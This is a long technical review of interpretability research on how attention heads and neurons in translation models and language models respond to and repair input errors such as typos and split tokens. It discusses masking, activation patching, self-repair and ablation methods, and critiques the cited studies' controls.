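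Forcing the attention weights could also show whether robustness heads repair a word by attending to adjectives, nouns or verbs. The test would need contrastive translation pairs for sentences with errors, such as "The report are late", where the original had "reports". The model would choose between "Los informes llegan tarde" (plural) and "El informe llega tarde" (singular). If lowering a head's weight from "report" to "are" made the model choose the singular more often, but had no effect on the correct sentence, the head would be using the verb to repair the noun.

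### Training one head at a time

Forcing attention requires knowing where the antecedent is, so an ordinary translation system cannot use it. Mąka and colleagues therefore trained single heads to produce the forced attention weights themselves, changing only the query and key parameters of the chosen head. Mąka and colleagues later did the same with EuroLLM. The table gives the contrastive accuracy for German, in per cent. The OPUS-MT rows all concern the influential head in the last decoder layer.

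| Model | Before | Attention forced to 0.99 | After training the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT, no context | 81.46 | 87.17 | 86.42 |
| OPUS-MT, one context sentence | 78.35 | 83.53 | 82.08 |
| OPUS-MT, three context sentences | 79.08 | 86.28 | 82.04 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B, layer 19, head 4 | 83.14 | 85.98 | 85.86 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B, layer 21, head 15 | 83.14 | 86.72 | 84.14 |

(The model without context was tested only on examples with the antecedent in the same sentence, so its scores are not comparable with the others.)

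Training kept between 28% and 96% of the gain from forcing. A head can learn to attend to the antecedent only if the vectors it receives contain enough information to identify it, which may be why some heads kept less of the gain. General translation quality hardly changed. BLEU on a separate test set changed by at most 0.15 points for OPUS-MT, and COMET was stable for EuroLLM, though EuroLLM's BLEU fell by half a point in one case.

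These results show that adjusting one head can be enough to improve one kind of decision, but not that ordinary fine-tuning works this way, because the researchers chose the head and froze everything else. Issam and colleagues, by contrast, let the whole encoder change. A similar experiment on input errors would train a single robustness head on faulty sentences and measure how much of the gap between clean and noisy scores this closes. If the result came close to that of training the whole encoder, one head would be enough for most of the added repair, even if ordinary fine-tuning uses many.

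### Translation heads and language heads

The strongest claim that a few heads matter comes from a study of language models. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma, Qwen and Llama models translating ten languages to and from English. They divided translation into two subtasks, writing in the right language and keeping the meaning of the source, and looked for the heads responsible for each.

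They gave the model a prompt with five example translations, followed by a sentence to translate. There was no instruction, so the model had to work out the task from the examples. They then spoiled the examples in one of two ways:

- To find "language heads", they replaced the translations with correct ones in various other languages, which hides the target language.
- To find "translation heads", they replaced them with unrelated sentences in the right language, which hides the fact that the task is to translate.

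While the model processed a spoiled prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average output over many good prompts. The head's score is the resulting rise in the log probability of the correct next token. For example, if the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.20, the score is log 4, or 1.39. Since a sentence has many tokens, they measured the score at the point in the translation where the model's predictions from good and spoiled prompts differed most.

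In each of the 20 translation directions, only 5 to 10 heads (fewer than 1%) stood out, and they were largely the same heads across directions. Lasnier and colleagues describe the language heads and translation heads as mostly separate. Among the top 5% of each kind in one Gemma model, the Jaccard index (the number of shared heads divided by the number in either set) was 0.13, which means that each set shares about 23% of its heads with the other. Two random sets of that size would share about 5%, so the overlap is larger than chance would predict, although most heads in each set are not shared.

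To test whether these heads are sufficient for translation, the researchers gave the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model a sentence with no instruction or examples and added the average outputs of the top heads to its residual stream. With about 1% of the heads from each group, the model translated about as well as with an explicit instruction. Adding outputs from only one group did not work.

In another experiment, the outputs of the top heads were set to zero while the model was given an explicit instruction. When translating from English, the model mixed several languages in one sentence without 1% of the heads in the language group. Without the translation heads, it often repeated the source or translated it badly. When translating into English, it still wrote in English in both cases, presumably because that is its default, but masking the translation heads badly damaged the quality. Masking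 random heads had much less effect.

Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) used stricter controls in *The Interlingua Hypothesis* and found a smaller contrast. In a Llama model and an Aya model, they looked for heads that make the correct translation more likely when the model is given the matching source sentence. They then masked the top ten heads for each target language by replacing their outputs with averages. This lowered BLEU about twice as much as masking ten random heads from the same layers.

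The same top heads also mattered for answering multiple-choice questions in a single language, so they are not used only for translation. They mattered less for telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, which is weak evidence that translating and noticing grammatical errors depend on partly different heads, at least in these models.

### Why a few translation heads need not mean a few repair heads

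The examples in Lasnier and colleagues' spoiled prompts are correctly spelt, grammatical sentences in the wrong combination, and the model lacks information about the task. This information is the same for every sentence in a given translation direction, so a fixed vector can supply it.

Their method is also suited to finding this kind of information because it inserts a head's average output. An average over many sentences conveys the instruction to write French as well as any single output does, but it loses whatever was specific to one sentence. A head whose output depends on the word being translated would therefore tend to score low. This may partly explain why the method did not find the heads that an earlier study had identified as matching output words to source words. Lasnier and colleagues attribute the difference to the aims of the two studies.

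The repair an error needs depends on the sentence. The encoder has to add one vector to "a" before "apple" and a different one to "the report" before "are". A search that uses averages would probably miss the heads responsible, because no fixed vector can make both repairs. Its finding that 5 to 10 heads stand out is therefore not evidence that repair is concentrated in equally few heads.

A version for input errors would take each head's output from the correct sentence and insert it at the noisy word. For a head that repairs the error, this would make the translation worse, because the head's output from the correct sentence contains no repair. Suppose that one component of the vector is 5 for the clean word and 2 for the noisy one, and that a head adds 3 to the noisy word and nothing to the clean word, so that both end up at 5. Inserting the head's clean output replaces the 3 with 0 and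 leaves the noisy word at 2. If the head were instead passing the error on to other words, inserting its clean output at those words would improve the translation. A search for heads that restore the right answer would naturally keep only those with positive scores, meaning that their clean output improves the translation. It would therefore find the heads that spread the error and discard the ones that repair it.

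## Heads that respond to typos in language models

Another way to look for heads that repair errors is to find the ones that behave differently when a text contains an error. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) looked for such "typo heads", and for "typo neurons" (single units in the feed-forward networks), in ten language models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families.

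### A dictionary task with typos

The models had to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". Tsuji and colleagues took 62,643 definitions from WordNet, a lexical database, and for each model kept the 5,000 for which it gave the correct word the highest probability (1,000 for the Llama models). Every model therefore answered correctly on all of its definitions without typos.

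They used gradients to find the token in each definition that mattered most for the answer and inserted a random letter or digit into it, as in "a youneg swan". One such typo lowered accuracy to 0.69 for the smallest Llama model and to 0.96 for the largest Qwen model. This is a harsher test than most real typos would be, because the typo always falls in the most important word of a very short text.

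### The split control

A typo usually changes a word's tokens as well as its spelling. For example, "young" is one token, but "youneg" is split into two tokens, "you" and "neg". A head that behaves differently on "youneg" may be responding only to this split.

Language models often have to put words together from pieces. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) split one-token words into several pieces and compared the vector at the last piece with the stored vector of every token in the vocabulary. In the best layer of Llama2-7B, the closest match was the original word in over 80% of cases. When they misspelt the words instead, the closest match was the correctly spelt word in about 40% of cases. A model therefore processes a misspelt word much as it processes a correct word split into pieces, so an experiment on typos has to separate repairing the spelling from joining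 the pieces.

Tsuji and colleagues therefore made a third, "split" version of each definition. It is spelled correctly but has as many tokens as the version with the typo, with "young" split into "y" and "oung", for example. A head that only merges pieces should behave similarly on the split and typo versions.

### Scoring heads by how widely they attend

The head score measures how far a head's attention is from uniform. In these models each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. If there are m of them and the attention weights are P, the measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between P and equal weights, divided by its maximum, log₂ m. This works out as

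1 − H(P) / log₂ m

where H(P) = −Σ p log₂ p is the entropy of the weights. The result is 0 if the head attends to all tokens equally and 1 if it attends to only one. For example, weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.32, while weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 give 0.04.

Adding up these values over all tokens in a text and averaging over texts gives the head a score s for each version of the data. Its response to typos is

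Δ = s(typo) − max(s(clean), s(split))

The average Δ was slightly negative in every model, between −0.003 and −0.005. In each model, the most negative Δ of any head was about ten times the size of the most positive. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that heads fix typos by attending broadly to the context rather than focusing on specific tokens.

A negative Δ is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Because Δ subtracts the larger of two scores, it tends to be negative even when a typo has no effect. For example, if a head's three scores are 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32 in random order, Δ averages −0.007. This could explain the negative averages, but is unlikely to explain the tenfold difference at the extremes.

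Δ can also be negative for a head that attends more narrowly to text with a typo than to clean text. Suppose a head that merges pieces scores 0.30 on clean text, 0.40 on split words and 0.36 on typos, because the pieces of a misspelt word are harder to match. Its Δ is 0.36 − 0.40 = −0.04, even though the typo raised its score from 0.30. Most of the typo heads also attend strongly to the start-of-text token, a common attention sink. If a typo shifts a little weight away from the sink, Δ falls whether or not the head uses the words that gain the weight. *Word Form Matters* (2025), a study of words with scrambled letters, found that the surrounding context had little influence on how well models recovered a word's meaning.

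Δ also cannot separate heads that repair typos from heads that typos disturb, as Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge. In their examples, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model is given the definition "not refined or processed" with "processed" misspelled as "pbrocessed". One typo head, in layer 2, tracks sentence boundaries, and they judge that the typo merely disturbs it. Another, in layer 5, connects words with related meanings, and they think it helps to repair the typo. They base both judgements on the attention weights for this one definition.

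### Masking the typo heads

Masking is a better way to find out what the heads contribute. Tsuji and colleagues used 100 definitions to select the 1.5% of heads with the largest Δ in either direction (3, 10 and 22 heads in the three Gemma models). They masked these heads together and measured accuracy on the remaining definitions, then did the same with an equal number of random heads. Each cell gives accuracy on clean input, then on input with one typo.

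| Model | No masking | Random heads masked | Typo heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.00 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.80 | 0.81 / 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.00 / 0.93 | 0.80 / 0.76 | 0.89 / 0.81 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.00 / 0.95 | 0.35 / 0.33 | 0.69 / 0.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 1.00 / 0.92 | 0.97 / 0.88 | 0.46 / 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.00 / 0.92 | 0.55 / 0.53 | 0.39 / 0.37 |

In the other five models, either kind of masking reduced accuracy to below 0.2, so the comparison is uninformative there.

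On input with typos, masking the typo heads lowered performance more than masking random heads did in the smallest Gemma model, but much less in the largest. Tsuji and colleagues infer that typo heads matter more in smaller models. But masking them lowered performance on clean input by about as much, or more. The smallest Gemma model lost 19 points on clean input and 11 on input with typos, and the largest lost 31 and 28. The smaller Qwen model, where the typo heads differed most from the random ones, lost 54 and 51.

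The gap between clean and noisy accuracy grows only in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, from 7 points to 8, which could be due to rounding. The gap would grow if these heads repaired typos, so they seem to be useful for the task in general. *Tracing Typos in LLMs*, a forum post that measured how single heads affect a model's predictions, also found a head that mattered both with and without typos.

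The random control is also unstable. On input with typos, masking random heads lowered the smaller Qwen model's score by 4 points and the largest Gemma model's by 62. A few random heads may include one that the model needs. Tsuji and colleagues ran every experiment only once, so we can't tell whether the difference between 0.75 with typo heads masked and 0.80 with random heads masked is real. Repeating the test with many random sets would show how much the control varies.

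The masking itself may account for some of the damage. Tsuji and colleagues set all of a head's "attention scores" to 0. If these are the weights after the softmax, the head adds nothing to the residual stream. If they are the scores before the softmax, the head attends to every token equally, so a head that normally attends to the start token instead adds a mixture of information from all the tokens.

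### Typo neurons

Feed-forward networks also help to join the pieces of a split word. When Kaplan and colleagues removed the feed-forward updates that carried the whole word, which came from about 5% of layers, the share of split words they could decode fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random updates had almost no effect.

Tsuji and colleagues scored each neuron by its average activation at the misspelt word and the answer. As with heads, they subtracted the larger of the clean and split values from the typo value. They then set the top 0.5% of neurons to zero. Masking random neurons was a much more stable control than masking random heads. It changed accuracy by at most 3 points in nine of the ten models.

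Masking the typo neurons lowered accuracy on both kinds of input in every model. In seven models the gap between clean and typo input stayed the same or shrank, so there is no sign that these neurons deal specifically with typos. The other three are Qwen models:

| Model | Gap, no masking | Gap, random neurons masked | Gap, typo neurons masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
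| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

This is the study's best evidence for units that help specifically with typos. It needs replicating, because the gap shrank from 0.08 to 0.06 in the remaining Qwen model, which has 7 billion parameters. The masking tests also left out the split versions, so the wider gaps could partly reflect trouble with words that are split into pieces.

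All three model families had many typo neurons in their middle layers, but Gemma also had many in its early layers, while Llama and Qwen had many in their late layers. Tsuji and colleagues infer that early and late layers fix typos from nearby tokens and middle layers from the wider context. This inference relies on earlier work about what layers at different depths generally do, because they did not mask the early, middle and late neurons separately.

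They also compared 100 definitions that a Gemma model got right despite a typo and 100 that it got wrong. In the two larger models, more of the typo neurons were in early layers when the answer was wrong. So some early neurons that respond to typos may be a sign of damage.

### Rebuilding words from single characters

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, tested the most extreme form of splitting. They gave models correctly spelled questions split into single characters, so that "gas" became "g", "a" and "s". They wanted to know whether the models work with the characters directly or first rebuild the words.

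At each layer, they compared the vector at every character with the stored vectors of all tokens in the vocabulary and listed the five best matches. They counted a token of the normal input as recovered if it appeared in any of these lists. For example, if "gas" is among the five best matches for the vector at "s" in layer 6, the model has recovered "gas" by that layer. The recovery score is the share of the question's distinct tokens recovered. A stricter version, which counted only matches at the word's own characters, gave slightly lower scores but the same pattern.

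These are the results for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, in per cent:

| Model | Accuracy, normal tokens | Change with single characters | Recovery score in the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8 | −3.5 | 96.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.6 | −2.3 | 53.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6 | −35.8 | 69.9 |

The Qwen model loses the least accuracy, yet only about half of its words are recoverable. It may not need the others, or it may represent them in a form that this method misses. The layer at which words become recoverable may matter more than how many do. Gemma recovers most of them in early layers, while Llama recovers about a quarter early and most of the rest in its middle and late layers. Within the Gemma and Qwen families, larger models recover more words in early layers and handle single characters better.

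All these models had instruction training, which may matter. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that pretrained models could not write coherent text after an unusually tokenized prompt until they had supervised fine-tuning.

To test whether the models use the recovered words, Yang and colleagues removed from each character's vector its component along the direction of the word it belongs to, in every layer from a chosen one to the last. Accuracy fell substantially when they started in early layers and hardly at all when they started in late ones. But starting early also alters more layers, so it would probably do more damage even if the directions had nothing to do with words. Removing random directions from the same layers would have been a useful control.

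Their other intervention blocks attention between the characters of the same word. It sets the scores for these pairs to −∞ before the softmax, so their weights become zero, and leaves all other scores unchanged. Blocking this attention in the first five layers lowered the recovery scores of all three models on all four sets of questions. Accuracy also fell substantially when the blocking began in early layers and continued to the end, and much less when it began late.

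In one example, the damage was limited to a single word. Given "What is the capital of France?" split into single characters, a model answered "Paris" with a probability of 0.9998. When Yang and colleagues blocked attention only among the letters of "France", the probability of "Paris" fell to 0.18, with "Rome" next at 0.17 and "Berlin" at 0.12. The most likely answers were still capitals, but the model no longer reliably identified the country.

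### A necessary pattern without a necessary head

Yang and colleagues blocked attention within words in every head of a layer at once and did not test single heads. Their results show that models need this attention, but not how many heads provide it.

Suppose that eight heads each add 1 to the part of a vector that identifies "France", and that later layers recognise the word if the total is at least 5. Masking any one head leaves 7, so a search that masks heads one at a time would find that none matters. Even masking three leaves 5, which is enough. Blocking the attention in all eight leaves 0, and the later layers no longer recognise the word. If one head added the whole 8, blocking the attention everywhere would have the same effect. The blocking experiment therefore cannot show whether a function is spread over many heads or depends on a single one.

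Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested single heads. In Llama2-7B, the pieces "po" and "or" give a vector close to that of "poor", but "err" and "or" fail to give one close to "error". Busigin and Pinter took the attention output at "or" in the first case and inserted it in the second, then measured how far the vector near the end of the network moved towards "poor". They repeated this with thousands of pairs. Inserting the output of all 32 heads in the second layer closed 53% of the gap, more than for any other layer.

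Three heads in that layer together closed 39%, so they account for most of the effect. One closed 17% alone, and the other two closed 7% as a pair. These add up to only 24%, so testing the heads separately would underestimate their joint effect.

Busigin and Pinter also found that, in words cut into five pieces, the middle pieces pass information about the first piece to the last and can stand in for one another. Corrupting all the middle pieces at once did 1.6 times the total damage of corrupting each one separately. This experiment corrupted positions in the text rather than heads, but heads that compensate for each other would produce the same result.

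So a few heads do much of the merging of word pieces in at least one model, Llama2-7B, the only one in which Busigin and Pinter tested single heads. Where the merging happened varied across the twelve models they studied. Models that encode relative positions mostly completed it within the first few layers, while those that add a learned vector for each absolute position took 5 to 10 layers. The translation models in which Issam and colleagues identified robustness heads also use absolute positions, so they may merge words gradually too. Nobody has tested this in their encoders.

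### Response, effect and pattern

The studies define the heads they look for differently, so a head can meet one definition and fail the others. Tsuji and colleagues select heads whose attention responds to typos, while Issam and colleagues select robustness heads by the effect of masking them. Yang and colleagues study a pattern of attention, regardless of which heads produce it.

For example, a head may always attend from the last piece of a word to the earlier ones, whether or not the word is misspelt. Its Δ could then be close to zero even if the head is essential for recognising the word. The three heads in Llama2-7B show how this could happen. When Busigin and Pinter exchanged only the attention weights between two words, almost nothing changed, because nearly all the information was in the value vectors. Δ is calculated only from attention weights, so it does not measure differences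 in the value vectors.

A suitable attention pattern is not enough to show that a head helps, either. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted invisible characters after every character of a text. When they inserted three each time, some heads in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model still attended mainly to the real characters. But with that much noise, a larger Qwen model solved only 2–3% of a set of maths problems, compared with about 95% without noise. Zhuo and colleagues did not mask any of these heads.

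The split versions that Tsuji and colleagues made would allow a better test. One could mask heads on both the split and the typo versions, select the heads whose masking does more harm on the typo versions, and check the result on definitions not used in the selection. Both versions have the same number of tokens, so token count could not explain a larger loss on typos. Wrong articles such as "a" for "an" rarely need this control, because the wrong and right words are usually both single tokens.

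## Recovery from corrupted input when heads are removed

Tsuji and colleagues masked heads they had selected for their response to typos. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) masked heads without selecting them first, and a small model handled corrupted input almost as well as before. They conclude that recovery does not rely on any single specialised head.

### Number sequences and damaged questions

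Garg and Beck trained two small transformers, one with 4 layers and one with 10, to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8 or 2, 5, 3, 6, 4. Each layer has eight attention heads and no feed-forward network, so only the heads add anything to the residual stream. Every whole number up to 13,000 is a single token, and all the training sequences were correct. To test the models, they replaced between 10% and 90% of the numbers, but never the last one, with 0, a number within the sequence's range, or a number outside it. When zeros replaced 30% of the numbers, the 10-layer model still predicted the next number correctly 67% of the time.

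The model can give the right answer without restoring the corrupted input, although this ability has been called "context restoration". In 10, 20, 0, 40, 50, it can ignore the 0 and predict 60 from the last two numbers. A translation model can ignore a wrong article if the noun determines the right one, but it can't ignore a misspelt noun, because it has to translate it. The number models were also trained with dropout, which sets random values inside a network to zero, so their training included some missing information but no wrong numbers.

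The second setting uses five pretrained language models from the Gemma, OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models answered science questions, commonsense questions and questions about a short passage. Garg and Beck deleted words, replaced words with function words such as "the" and "of", shuffled the inner letters of words or inserted irrelevant sentences. Deleting and replacing words did the most damage. The answer options stayed intact in the science and commonsense tests, so some correct answers may be guesses. One science question with half its content replaced begins "an wants to warm or a the by rubbing them", and the right option is "dry palms".

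### Activation patching

Activation patching can replace any part of a network's internal state, including a head's output, with the state from a run on a different input, to see how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for it, including causal tracing and interchange intervention. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". One then runs it again, replacing the vector at one layer and position with the vector from "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the answer changes to "Paris", that vector carries the information that distinguishes the two sentences.

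Garg and Beck patched whole groups of positions. For the sequence 10, 20, 30, 40, the procedure would be:

1. Run the clean sequence and save the vectors at every layer.
2. Run the corrupted sequence 10, 0, 30, 40 and record the logit of the correct answer, 50. (A logit is a token's score before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities.)
3. Run the corrupted sequence again, but at one layer replace the vector at the corrupted position with the saved one. Record how much the logit changes.
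4. Do the same for the clean positions instead.

In the first layer of the 10-layer model, patching a corrupted position changed the logit about 20 times as much as patching a clean one. A few layers later, patching clean positions had the larger effect, and in the late layers nearly all of the effect came from patching the last position, where the model makes its prediction. The language models showed the same shift, at a depth that varied with the task. Garg and Beck describe this as a two-phase repair process.

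Patching has an effect only where the corrupted run still differs from the clean run in a way that affects the answer. If a model had completely repaired an error by layer 3, patching layer 4 would change nothing at any position. The effects therefore show where damage remains, not where the model repairs it. The architecture also explains much of the shift. Before the first layer, the vectors at clean positions are the same in both runs, so patching them has no effect. After the last layer, only the final position affects the prediction. An error that the model fails to repair would produce the same shift.

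In the 10-layer model, the vector at the last position kept a cosine similarity of about 0.95 to its clean version when the model got the answer right. When the model got the answer wrong, the similarity fell to about 0.40 by the last layer. A difference in the last layer is almost inevitable because the model computes its answer from this vector, but the similarity also predicted success in earlier layers.

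The decoder in a translation model reads the vectors of all the source words, so the effect of an input error does not have to move to one position in the encoder. The wrong word's own vector therefore matters up to the last encoder layer, unless the decoder ignores it.

### Uniform attention in one layer at a time

For the head test, Garg and Beck took the 10-layer model one layer at a time and made 4, 6 or all 8 of the layer's heads attend equally to the current token and every earlier one. They drew three random sets of heads for each size. The corrupted numbers were zeros. The table gives the accuracy averaged over the ten layers.

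| Numbers corrupted | No heads changed | 4 heads | 6 heads | All 8 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.949 | 0.950 | 0.939 | 0.953 |
| 30% | 0.670 | 0.683 | 0.653 | 0.650 |
| 50% | 0.226 | 0.189 | 0.200 | 0.225 |

Accuracy stays within four percentage points of the baseline even when selective attention is disabled in every head of a layer. This is good evidence that a typical layer has no indispensable head.

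One layer could still matter without changing the average much. If changing all eight heads lowered accuracy from 0.670 to 0.470 in one layer and had no effect in the other nine, the average would be 0.650, as in the table. The averages for 10% and 50% corruption allow for only a much smaller drop in a single layer. Garg and Beck report standard deviations, but these match the spread of individual right and wrong answers, so they do not show how much the layers differ. For example, the standard deviation they give for the 0.650 average is 0.477, which equals √(0.65 × 0.35).

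A small set of heads spread over several layers would also pass this test. Suppose one head in layer 2, one in layer 5 and one in layer 8 can each compute the step between the clean numbers. Changing any one layer would leave at least two of them intact, so accuracy would stay the same. Recovery would still be highly concentrated, because it would depend on only three of the model's 80 heads.

Garg and Beck infer that repair draws on the accumulated residual stream rather than on a single specialised head. But the residual stream is not an alternative to heads, because in a model without feed-forward networks, heads add everything beyond the initial token vectors. The result suggests that heads in more than one layer contribute to repair or can replace each other, but it does not show how many such heads there are.

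The choice of zeros makes the test easier, too. Garg and Beck trained probes to tell corrupted sequences from clean ones using the vector at the last position, and scored the probes by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In the first layer, the AUC was 0.978 when the corruption used zeros but only 0.599 when it used numbers from the sequence's own range. A wrong article or preposition is more like a number from the sequence's range, because it is an ordinary word that is wrong only in context. Garg and Beck did not mask heads in the pretrained language models or test any encoder-decoder models.

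### Fine-tuning on corrupted sequences

Garg and Beck also fine-tuned the 10-layer model on sequences with some numbers replaced by zeros, using the original sequences as targets. Before fine-tuning, accuracy fell to 50% when 40% of the numbers were corrupted. After fine-tuning on sequences with half their numbers corrupted, accuracy didn't fall to 50% until 90% were corrupted. Accuracy on clean sequences fell only from 0.999 to 0.997, but training with 90% of the numbers corrupted lowered it to 0.600. Fine-tuning a Llama model on damaged questions also generally helped, but the best amount of damage depended on the task.

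The fine-tuned number model also responded more linearly to corruption. Garg and Beck took the difference e between the corrupted and clean vectors at the last position and added a fraction α of it to the clean vector. They then compared the change in the correct answer's logit with α∇g·e, the change that the gradient ∇g predicts. The error is the gap between the two, and it is small when the response is nearly linear. For example, if the gradient predicts a drop of 4 at α = 1 and the logit drops by 12, the error is 8. In the last layer, these errors were six to eight times as large for sequences the model got wrong as for those it got right. Fine-tuning reduced the errors relative to the length of e.

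A linear response can still be harmful, since the error is zero whenever the gradient predicts the drop exactly, even if the drop is 12. The measure also describes how the rest of the network reacts to a changed vector, and does not identify the heads that produced that vector.

Garg and Beck do not report masking heads after fine-tuning, so their results cannot show whether the added robustness depends on a few heads. At high corruption, masking heads would be a more sensitive test on the fine-tuned model than on the original. With half the numbers corrupted, the original model is right only 22.6% of the time, so it has little accuracy to lose.

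### Self-repair

Masking every layer in turn can still miss important heads because later layers compensate for the masking. This compensation, called self-repair, is different from the repair of errors in the input, such as a typo or a wrong article.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, named it after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace those it lost. They masked whole attention layers of Chinchilla 7B, a language model with 32 layers, on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. They compared two measures of a layer's importance:

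- The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the answer.
- The total effect is how much the logit changes when one masks the layer and lets all later layers react.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect of masking a layer was smaller than its direct effect. It should be at least as large, because masking a layer can also disrupt the layers after it. Instead, later layers compensated. After McGrath and colleagues masked attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely answer, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these changes made up for about 70% of the loss. At layer 23, the direct effect of the masked layer accounted for 92% of the variance in the compensation. The model had trained without dropout, so dropout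 cannot be the only cause of the compensation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same with single heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the next token but masking it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and masking a head sometimes raised the logit. They identified two mechanisms for self-repair.

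One cause of this recovery is layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Suppose the stream contributes 20 to the correct token and the divisor is 2, so the logit is 10. Removing a head that contributes 1 leaves 19, which would give a logit of 9.5 if the divisor stayed the same. But the stream is now slightly shorter. If the divisor falls to 1.96, the logit is 19 / 1.96 = 9.69, so it drops by only 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed what it does. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat this figure as a rough indication.

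The other mechanism is "anti-erasure". If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, masking the head removes both contributions, and the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect, but they differed between texts. For one head, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

Layers also counteract each other when nothing has been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven language model families, a layer's contribution tended to partly oppose the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 and values as low as −0.4. When they removed the earlier layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the similarity became positive, so the next layer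 partly replaced what was missing. The effect was strongest in early layers. They caution that this compensation may have a different cause from the ordinary corrections, because a network never encounters such a state in normal use.

Issam and colleagues measure a word's vector as it enters the next layer, before later layers can compensate. Their score for the robustness heads therefore avoids most self-repair, but it also counts changes that the next layer may reverse. A translation score after masking would include both the reversal and the compensation. These self-repair studies all used decoder-only models, so the size of either effect in a translation encoder is unknown.

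### Backups and counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent backups do not switch on when a component fails. They are counterweights, which oppose the component all the time and oppose it less when its signal weakens. In four language models judging whether statements were true, they varied the signal λ of one or two important neurons from 1 (normal) through 0 (no difference between true and false) to −1 (reversed). A later unit's contribution to the verdict followed a straight line,

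E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is a constant and γ is negative for a counterweight. With own = 0.5 and γ = −0.8, the contribution is −0.3 normally, 0.5 when the signal is absent and 1.3 when it is reversed. A backup that switches on should instead stay at its normal level until the signal falls far enough, then jump.

Of the 81 units tested, 68 responded reliably to the signal, 52 of them as counterweights. Lines fitted to results at three values of λ also predicted the results at values in between fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose outputs relate to truth or falsity, so counterweights may be less common among other units.

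Masking a head correctly measures what the model gains from it if a counterweight normally cancels part of its effect, but underestimates its contribution if a backup takes over only when the head is missing. For a head that adds 1, masking lowers the total by 0.3 if a counterweight normally removes 0.7, and also if a backup supplies 0.7 in the head's absence. The model normally gains only 0.3 in the first case, but the full 1 in the second.

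### What to put in place of a head

The result of masking a head also depends on what replaces its output. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes replacing it with zeros, with an average, or with the head's output on another text drawn at random, which is called resampling.

In an invented example, a head tells the article "a" whether the next noun begins with a vowel. One component of its value vectors is 11 for such nouns and 9 for all other words, and the head attends only to the noun. One noun in five begins with a vowel. In "She bought a apple", the component at "a" is:

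| Replacement | Value at "a" | Information left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | The noun begins with a vowel |
| Zero | 0 | None, and the value never occurs normally |
| Mean | 9.4 | None |
| Resampling | 9 (80% of the time) or 11 (20%) | About a noun in another sentence |
| Uniform attention | 9.5 | A trace of "apple" |

If later layers are adapted to a head output near 10, replacing that output with zero disrupts them more than replacing it with its mean. In *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024), replacing the outputs of the first-layer heads with their means raised a small model's error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, so what those heads add hardly depends on the input. Mean replacement can also fail if one computes the means separately for each position. At a position that only the longest text reaches, the mean is that text's own output, so the replacement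 changes nothing.

With uniform attention, the value would be 9 if the sentence had no noun beginning with a vowel, so later layers could still use the difference between 9 and 9.5. A head that already spreads its attention widely would hardly change. Garg and Beck call their method mean ablation, but it keeps an average over the sequence that the model is processing. Their result might be less favourable with a true mean over many sequences.

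Replacing a head's output with zeros and replacing it with its mean sometimes give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) masked the five heads most important for a set of maths problems in a Llama model. Performance fell by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means, but by only about 6% when the study masked five random heads. In *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), by contrast, mean replacement hardly distinguished two groups of heads: masking either group lowered the score from about 60 to about 50. The study used zeros instead, and interprets the results only as showing what happens when a group is completely off. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that zero replacement made more components seem necessary. Rushing and Nanda advise against zero replacement because it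 changes the length of the residual stream the most.

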